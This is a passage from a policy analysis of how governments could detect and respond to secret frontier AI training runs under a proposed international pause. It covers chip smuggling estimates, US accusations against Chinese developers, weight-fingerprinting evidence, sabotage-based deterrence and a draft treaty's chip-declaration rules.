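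Seismology is useful for detecting nuclear tests but can do little to detect a training run. Pumps and fans shake the ground so weakly that sensors must be close to the building. Sensors could therefore help confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but not search a country. Intercepting internet traffic is not much better, because the heaviest data exchange in a training run normally stays inside the cluster.

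Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state actively hiding its chips could keep a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents secret, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Combining detection methods should help, because a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill.

### Data centres under the sea

Some people have worried that a government could hide a large cluster on the seabed, where the water would cool it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser studied whether this would work for 100,000 H100-equivalents, a far larger cluster than anyone has put under water. Microsoft's best-known underwater experiment used 864 servers and drew about a quarter of a megawatt.

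They found that a finished cluster would be hard to detect. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies. Microphones in the water might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, so they would usually have to be inside the country's territorial sea. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone would not identify a data centre.

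Construction would be much easier to notice. The operator would need large pressure vessels, which few shipyards can make, and a power cable. Teague and colleagues count only about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, not all of them suitable, and monitors can track most by their radio transponders. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Some common faults need a technician to unplug or clean a part by hand.

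Teague and colleagues conclude that a concealed site on land is the more likely danger. Watching shipyards and cable ships, as they advise, would also come too late to detect a cluster finished before an agreement began.

### The people who know

An informant could reveal any of the three things monitors want to know: how many chips there are, what they are doing and how capable the resulting model is. An informant might also explain who ordered the run and why. The tip could come when the project hires its first engineers, or years after it ends.

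Many people could notice signs of a secret training run. Scher and colleagues mention researchers, data centre operators, equipment sellers and cooling technicians. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that developers had publicly credited for three well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These figures exclude many of the people who built and ran the data centres.

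Employing many people does not guarantee a leak, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. A secret AI project could also be much smaller, and Baker and colleagues warn that it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Small sites also employ fewer technicians who might talk.

Scher and colleagues expect plenty of whistleblowers, because governments would probably agree to a pause only if many people were already worried about AI. That is plausible in the countries that joined, but engineers in a holdout would be breaking no promise by training a large model, and they might be proud of it. Even a good informant's evidence would be private to the government that recruited them, and after Curveball, other governments would have reason to ask for more evidence.

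### Inspections and the six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check on large AI projects, which they call layers. They want each one to be strong enough to work if the others fail:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with repeat runs of some of the declared work
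- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The technical layers would rely on accounting for computing power. Inspectors would count the chips at a site and work out how much computing they could have done. They would then check the operator's records of what the chips did, for example by rerunning part of a job and comparing the results. If the records accounted for nearly all of that capacity, too little would be left for a forbidden run. Unlike a satellite photograph, this could provide positive evidence that a state had complied, even after the event if the operator had kept the right records.

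Accounting for "nearly all" computing may not be enough under a low cap. If the records for a site with 100,000 chips left 1% of the computing unexplained, the gap would equal the work of 1,000 chips, which could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap.

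Many of the devices needed for verification do not exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify compliance with rules about data centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Simpler inspections could start at once. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count chips, check a random sample of them and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. This would show how much computing capacity there was, but not what the chips were doing.

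The bigger problem is getting a holdout's consent, because national intelligence is the only one of the six layers that needs no cooperation from the suspected state, although other governments could still reward whistleblowers from abroad. Baker and colleagues treat satellite photographs and searches for hidden sites as only supplements, because a determined state could defeat them. Against a holdout, they would be some of the main evidence. Harack and colleagues think that governments working alone can learn in broad terms how a rival is investing in chips and power, but cannot count on regular access to the details of its computing.

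### Runs spread across many small sites

The calculations so far assume that a run takes place at one site. Developers have already trained models across more than one data centre, and researchers are finding ways to do it with less communication between sites. If this works at the frontier, each site could be too small to attract attention even if the whole run was enormous. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a cap on training depends on dangerous models needing large, monitored clusters, and lists distributed training among the main threats to that condition.

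Nobody knows how quickly distributed training will improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that physical detection of frontier runs could become unreliable within a decade, but says it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run on 100,000 chips split among 20 sites, which would cost 30% more. They think a government that wanted to cheat would gladly pay that, so monitors would have to watch much smaller sites.

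The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft agreement, is more confident. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that the draft's strict limits on unregistered chips would force a secret frontier run to use tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit every one. Governments would already have located most of the world's chips, and inspectors who found one site might find evidence leading to the rest. MIRI thinks such a network would almost certainly be discovered.

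This argument is reasonable for a member that cheats, if the agreement works as MIRI intends. It is weak for a holdout, which would not have registered its chips or admitted inspectors. A holdout might not need to spread out its training. It could openly run a large data centre, rent out most of the capacity and refuse to discuss the rest.

### Why compute is a shrinking measure

Even perfect records of computing would become a poorer guide to danger over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years.

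The work chips do per unit of electricity also grows about 1.6-fold a year. Together, the two trends would reduce the power needed for a given model almost fivefold a year, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. A month-long run that now draws 130 megawatts would draw under 6 megawatts two years later, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Both rates come from studies a few years old and may have changed, but even half that progress would be a serious problem for monitors.

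Using more compute to run a model can also make it more capable, and may be just as hard to detect. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small installations running a model could together use as much compute as one frontier installation, while each stayed below a detection threshold.

Distillation also weakens the link. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can give it some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the expensive training. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, and the best evidence would be a suspicious pattern of questions in the records of the company that owns the stronger model.

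These trends matter less if governments worry only about the most capable models at the time. Scher and Thiergart observe that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who are likely to stay ahead. Monitors could then concentrate on the largest clusters. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous whoever has it, monitors will have to watch smaller and smaller clusters each year.

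### Comparison with a nuclear test

| | Full-sized nuclear test | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Seismic stations detect it within minutes | Outsiders may learn of it months later, or never |
| **Certainty** | High that it happened, lower about the yield | High that a large site exists, low about what it computed |
| **Attribution** | Usually clear from the location | The chips' owner, the user and the host government may all differ |
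| **Publicity** | Many countries record the same waves | Images of large sites are public, but proof of a run is usually secret |
| **Timing** | After the device exists, usually before an arsenal | The site is visible before the model exists, but proof may come after the model is in use |

A nuclear test is easier to detect than a training run by most measures, but the difference would be less clear for a very small explosion. The 2020 tremor at Lop Nur left doubt about what had happened and even where. A training run on a hundred chips and an explosion of a few tonnes are both close to the limit of what outsiders can detect.

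Preparations for a frontier training run are easier to see than those for a nuclear test, because a frontier data centre takes a year or more to build and is too big to hide easily. Other governments can see it long before anyone trains a model there. American intelligence missed India's preparations for its nuclear tests in May 1998, whereas a private research group followed the construction at Horinger with photographs that anyone could buy. Every government can check those photographs for itself, so they are close to a public signal about capacity. The chip industry offers another early warning, because few factories can supply a large new site.

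That warning is most useful if governments will act on capacity, as Wohlstetter wanted them to with fissile material. They could ask about a site's purpose during construction, or withhold the chips. But most large data centres serve ordinary customers, so a government that treated each one as a violation would raise many false alarms.

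## How disputed AI accusations have been handled so far

Nobody has accused a state of breaking an AI pause, because no pause exists. The nearest cases are American accusations that Chinese companies trained models on restricted chips or on answers taken from American models. These accusations concern US export controls and private companies' terms of service, which China never agreed to and which don't forbid training a powerful model. But American officials had to decide how to respond to training they could not observe.

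### DeepSeek-R1 and what a release revealed

On 20 January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released a model called R1 and let anyone download its weights. R1 rivalled some of the best American models and seemed to have needed far less computing power. According to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*, R1 shook stock markets and made officials in Washington worry that China could catch up despite the export controls.

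Most of the early evidence about R1 came from DeepSeek. It had trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers under the first export rules, and the United States banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.6 million.

American officials doubted this account. A State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had H100s, which it could not legally buy, and had tried to use shell companies to get restricted chips. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Neither side published evidence that would settle the dispute.

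In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. He cited company records, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). His account supports DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s efficiently, though it does not rule out a hidden stock of H100s.

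R1 would have broken the cap that Scher and colleagues later proposed. At 40% of peak speed, 2,048 H800s would need about eight weeks for a training run of R1's estimated size. They would draw under 3 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. If the cap had been in force, the first evidence that every government could see might have been the model's release, when anyone could copy it.

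In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and it relaxed the rule in July. The rule applied to every Chinese buyer, so officials did not first have to establish how DeepSeek had trained R1.

### Accusations about banned chips

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of them from the model, but would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, Reuters, 2026). DeepSeek did not respond, Nvidia declined to comment,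 and the Chinese embassy criticised export controls in general. The press had reported smuggled chips at DeepSeek before, including in a report described in *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*, but outsiders still had no evidence they could check.

In July, about a week after another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The GB300 is a type of Blackwell chip. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

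Kratsios said Moonshot had broken US export rules, but owning restricted chips and using them abroad raise different legal questions. Sending a GB300 to China required an American licence, but Chinese companies could generally rent such chips in other countries, with some restrictions. The rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were less clear. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials thought some subsidiaries had bought the chips through a gap in the rules.

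Technical evidence came only in November, when Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of the models' weights. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. A program generates them from a starting value called a seed and divides the work among the chip's processor cores, so their arrangement depends on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for matches to these traces.

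Six models from four Chinese companies, including Kimi K3 and the two V4 models DeepSeek released in April, matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's previous generation, which includes the H100 and H800. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the six matches were far stronger than chance would produce. The weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the search without having to trust the US government.

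Even so, the analysis supports only part of the accusations. It shows which kind of chip produced the starting numbers, and DePue infers that the same kind did the training. He cannot tell where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. If DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, somebody probably broke American law to get them there, but if DeepSeek rented them abroad, it may not have broken any rules. The only public evidence for Inner Mongolia is still a claim by an unnamed official.

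### How many chips were smuggled?

Estimates of chip smuggling rely heavily on the cases that investigators and journalists have found. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS used reports from six news outlets and 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, but warns that the listings are patchy and probably unreliable.

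Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period through 2025 and counts H100-equivalents instead of chips. It estimates 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways, by looking at how chips leave legal supply chains and at how dealers sell them inside China.

The first method starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that smugglers diverted chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at its sites.

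The researchers reduce the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then increase it to allow for smuggling that nobody found. In a simplified version of this calculation, suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really did arrive:

total smuggled = known amount ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators detect 25% of smuggling, which puts the total at 600,000. A detection rate of 80% would put it at about 190,000, and a rate of 10% at 1.5 million. Epoch AI has little evidence for choosing among these rates. It bases the median partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the upper end of the range as 80% in the text but 60% in a note.

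The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers.

Each method alone gives a range whose top is about nine or ten times its bottom. Epoch AI gets a narrower, roughly fivefold range by averaging the two, which assumes that their errors partly cancel out. That may be optimistic, because both methods count some of the same chips and use some of the same news reports. The agreement with CNAS is also weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS.

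How the United States should respond depends on where in this range the true figure lies. If the low estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power and investigators already know about most of them, so prosecuting the known smugglers might be enough. If the high estimate is right, smuggled chips made up more than half, which means the export controls had largely failed and the United States would need broader rules or much stricter enforcement.

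The fine needed to deter smuggling depends on the same unknown detection rate. A smuggler who expects to gain G, and to be caught with probability d, has no financial reason to smuggle if the total penalty is above G ÷ d. This threshold is 1.25 times the gain if investigators catch 80% of smugglers, four times if they catch 25%, and ten times if they catch 10%. Officials would still need evidence about each company, because a national total doesn't show which ones are guilty.

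Even 290,000 H100-equivalents could together perform 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half hours, so a government enforcing a cap on training would care less about the exact number of chips than about where they were and whether enough of them were connected. Neither estimate covers those questions.

### The accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by training on those models' answers. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words)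 since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The agencies alleged that the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, switched routes automatically when an American company blocked them, and bought access through resellers who hid their customers' locations. But the agencies published no account records or traffic samples, so outsiders could not check who had sent the questions.

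Some details look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates still do not fit. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These mistakes are a reason to want to see the evidence behind the main accusation, though they do not make it false.

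Chinese developers' own publications are better evidence that they use distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to help train smaller models. These documents show that the practice is common, but not that the six companies ran the secret campaigns the agencies describe.

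China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

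The two governments were partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate, but object to how the companies gained access and what they copied. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, but breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime. AsiaOne reported that when American officials raised the issue privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

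Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Token counts do not settle the question, because a few billion tokens from American models would be a tiny share of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, but a small set of excellent examples late in training can have a large effect.

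The second view seems more likely. If distillation could replace most of the work, Chinese companies would have less reason to seek thousands of Blackwells. DePue's analysis suggests that several of them used such chips while, according to the agencies, they were distilling American models.

### How Washington responded

In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the department did not act. Listing would stop American companies from supplying DeepSeek without a licence. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from June 2026 that officials were holding back to avoid raising trade tensions. By then the department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

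The Megaspeed case also moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. But in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

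| Accusation or finding | Later American measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips (investigation opened in 2024) | New rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | About two years |
| DeepSeek used Blackwells (February 2026) | The same rule, which does not single out DeepSeek | Nearly nine months |
| Moonshot used Blackwells and distilled Fable 5 (July 2026) | Named in the agencies' public accusation, September 2026 | Seven weeks |
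| Six companies distilled American models (September 2026) | Federal civilian agencies told to stop using Chinese AI, October 2026 | About six weeks |
| A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets (early 2026) | Sanctions on five linked Chinese entities, October 2026 | Several months |

Only the last case in the table led to sanctions on particular Chinese organisations. They covered the company that the engineer, Linwei Ding, had founded in Shanghai, along with investors linked to it, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). A court had tested the evidence in public, which probably made the decision easier. But the targets were also much less important than DeepSeek or Alibaba, so sanctioning them had fewer drawbacks, and this case cannot show whether that or the evidence mattered more.

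The ban on Chinese AI in federal offices did not require proof of distillation either. On 20 October, China's commerce ministry objected to the ban as an abuse of national security (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

The rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November went further. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their users. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements. Tang reported that the rule took effect at once, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November. Because the rule also restricts renting chips abroad, the location of a company's chips matters less in future cases than it did in DeepSeek's. The licensing requirements also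 make trade harder for buyers in those five countries who have not been accused of anything.

Officials had agreed to blacklist DeepSeek before one of them accused it of using Blackwells, but they held back to protect relations with China, so doubt about the facts does not explain most of the delay. Their restraint resembles American tolerance of Pakistan's bomb in the 1980s. But concern about relations with China did not always prevent action, since the Commerce Department announced its new rule on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

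American AI companies have also tightened Chinese developers' access to their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. They can do this based on their own records, without having to convince anyone else. The agencies also advised them to give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. If a company wrongly suspected a customer, the customer would get worse answers and might never find out why.

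These cases provide almost no evidence about matching. American and Chinese companies were already training larger models as fast as they could, so neither country had a pause to abandon. Violating an agreed cap would also threaten other members' safety more directly than breaching a company's terms does, and those members might respond sooner.

### Could a release serve as a test explosion?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives outsiders evidence of what the model can do, and perhaps of how the company trained it. If the company also discloses the model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate the compute used. DePue estimated this way that DeepSeek's V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But developers can hide more next time. Now that they know about the chip fingerprint, they could generate a model's starting numbers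 on different hardware.

A striking result can reveal what a model can do even if the developer keeps the weights secret. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about distances between points in a plane. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), in The Decoder, reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the counterexample and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

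Anyone with enough skill or the right software can check such a proof, much as many countries can record the same seismic wave. These results are therefore strong public evidence that the companies have powerful unreleased models. They also set a latest possible date for the training, but the model might have been ready days or months earlier, and the company decides when to publish.

The proofs reveal even less about how the companies trained the models. A result might come from a larger training run, a better algorithm, more computing power while the model works on the problem, or human help. Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, in number theory, on the same day as Anthropic's result. A team of AI agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 produced DeepMind's proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's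 *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Nobody could work out from the proof how many FLOP went into training Gemini 4, or whether the training exceeded a cap.

Governments also choose when to test a nuclear weapon, but they have a technical reason to test. An AI developer can test a model thoroughly inside its own data centre. The absence of a release or published result is therefore much weaker evidence that a developer lacks an advanced model than the absence of a nuclear test is that a government lacks a hydrogen bomb.

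The companies that published these proofs had good reasons to announce what their models could do. Under a pause, such an announcement might expose a violation, so a developer that had broken the cap would have reason to keep quiet or credit the proof to a human mathematician.

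## Proposals for acting on suspected AI violations

Without public proof that a developer had broken a cap, other governments would have to act on suspicion or not act at all. Researchers and company leaders have proposed several ways to act on suspicion, which range from sabotage threats against the suspected project to a treaty that would make owning unregistered chips a violation. Supporters of these proposals disagree most about who should have to prove what.

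### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might dominate every other country if it controlled such a system, or destroy them if it lost control. Threatened governments would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged the United States and the Soviet Union from starting a nuclear war.

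Ideally, the threat would make attacks unnecessary, because a government that expected to lose its project would have little reason to start one. Data centres are large and hard to protect, so Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists without any treaty. If a government went ahead anyway, its rivals could begin with spying, move on to covert interference and open cyberattacks, and consider military strikes only if those failed.

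Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance which activities would provoke which responses. They would build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that both stayed vulnerable. They would also let inspectors check that a data centre was only running ordinary services, and the threat of sabotage would give reluctant governments a reason to accept inspections. In practice, a suspected government would have to prove its innocence, and its rival would decide whether it had done so.

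Nuclear deterrence depends much less on good intelligence. A government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM it has to act before the rival's AI is ready, on its own estimate of how far the rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold described four obstacles to making that estimate in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

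- The number of chips and data centres is an unreliable guide to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials partly for this reason.
- A breakthrough could come too quickly for rivals to confirm it and respond.
- Many companies develop advanced AI, some of them at several sites, so intelligence agencies have a great deal to watch.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, and a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

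Arnold imagines that the United States notices China stockpiling chips and prepares to sabotage the project, which is really a national cloud computing service. Each side would know that the other could make such a mistake, which would give both a reason to attack first. The illustrative monitor described earlier was right in 57% of its alarms, so governments that attacked after every such alarm would hit an innocent country in 43 cases out of 100.

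MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on the red line that would trigger sabotage if crossed. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this could leave too little time to react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described such a gradual change in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had started to help build its own successors across the industry, and dated the resulting acceleration only to "roughly this summer".

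MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular. A government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot see, so it cannot use that threat to win the inspections that would reveal one. It would have to threaten something else, such as property unconnected with dangerous AI, and other states would resist this as blackmail. Sabotage might also only slow a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

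Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think agreed steps of escalation are safer than leaving frightened governments to improvise. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified the threshold, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

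The first reply is fair, because MAIM did not create the rivalry. But a government that had prepared to sabotage its rivals, and had come to see this as legitimate self-defence, would probably be quicker to act on a false alarm. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a national blackout and only the American response would be uncertain. With a secret training run, the suspect might not know where the red line was, and its rivals might not know whether the suspect had crossed it.

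Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, limited sabotage would itself warn a rival that it had gone too far. The warning works only if the rival recognises the sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers it an advantage that some covert attacks leave few signs of intrusion, but a developer that blamed the damage on an ordinary fault would miss the warning.

### A treaty that requires states to declare their chips

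Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They think a treaty without verification would be ineffective and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI includes both inspections and force, and it changes what an accuser would have to prove.

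Under the training rules alone, an accuser would have to show that a run had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, or that a developer had passed 10^22 FLOP without approval. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models are already free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could forbid major changes.

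The draft avoids much of the difficulty by regulating chips as well. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips.

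Suppose inspectors found 500 H100s in an unregistered warehouse. To prove that the owner had broken the training cap, they would have to show that the chips had spent about 58 days on a single model at 40% of peak speed, and the owner might have deleted the records. They could prove a breach of the duty to declare just by counting the chips, whether or not the chips were switched on and whatever they had computed. Other governments could check the serial numbers themselves, so the evidence would be much closer to a public signal than an informant's story about a training run would be.

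The draft sets the limit at 16 chips because a cluster that small could not practically break the cap. Even under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Nuclear safeguards use the same principle, since inspectors who find undeclared nuclear material do not also have to find a bomb.

Under two other provisions, doubt would count against the suspect. Members would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. If inspectors could not be sure what a declared cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The Pressler Amendment placed the burden of proof similarly, but a data centre's owner could not satisfy the inspectors by reinterpreting a word.

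A member that suspected another of a violation would ask for an explanation and could expect one within five days. If it was not satisfied, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Those would cover few of a large country's data centres, so inspectors would need good tips about where to go.

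An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide whether a violation had occurred. It could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it could recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. A state that took such action would have to explain publicly what it had attacked and under what conditions it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

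The draft's weakest point is that the council could act only by consensus. China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory and veto findings against themselves, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint about Sverdlovsk in the Security Council. The draft partly makes up for this by providing for continuous monitoring of declared sites and giving both countries everything the inspectors learn. It would also let a member take protective action on "credible evidence" without the council's approval, subject to a later review. But in a dispute between the United States and China, this would come close to MAIM, because one power would judge the other on its own evidence.

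A limit as low as 16 chips would also produce minor breaches. A university that forgot to register 20 chips would be breaking the agreement, just like a ministry that hid 20,000. Inspectors could know exactly how many chips an owner had and still have to guess whether the owner meant to hide them, so governments would have to decide which breaches to overlook.

### A state that never joined

Finding an unregistered cluster in a holdout would not prove a breach, because treaties generally cannot bind states that have not accepted them.

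Scher and colleagues rely mainly on export controls. The coalition could apply these without proving that a holdout had done a training run, because everyone knows which states have joined. Holdouts could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but the coalition could cut off that access too. Export controls would work best against a country that had few chips and could not make its own. They would do little about chips a holdout bought before the agreement began.

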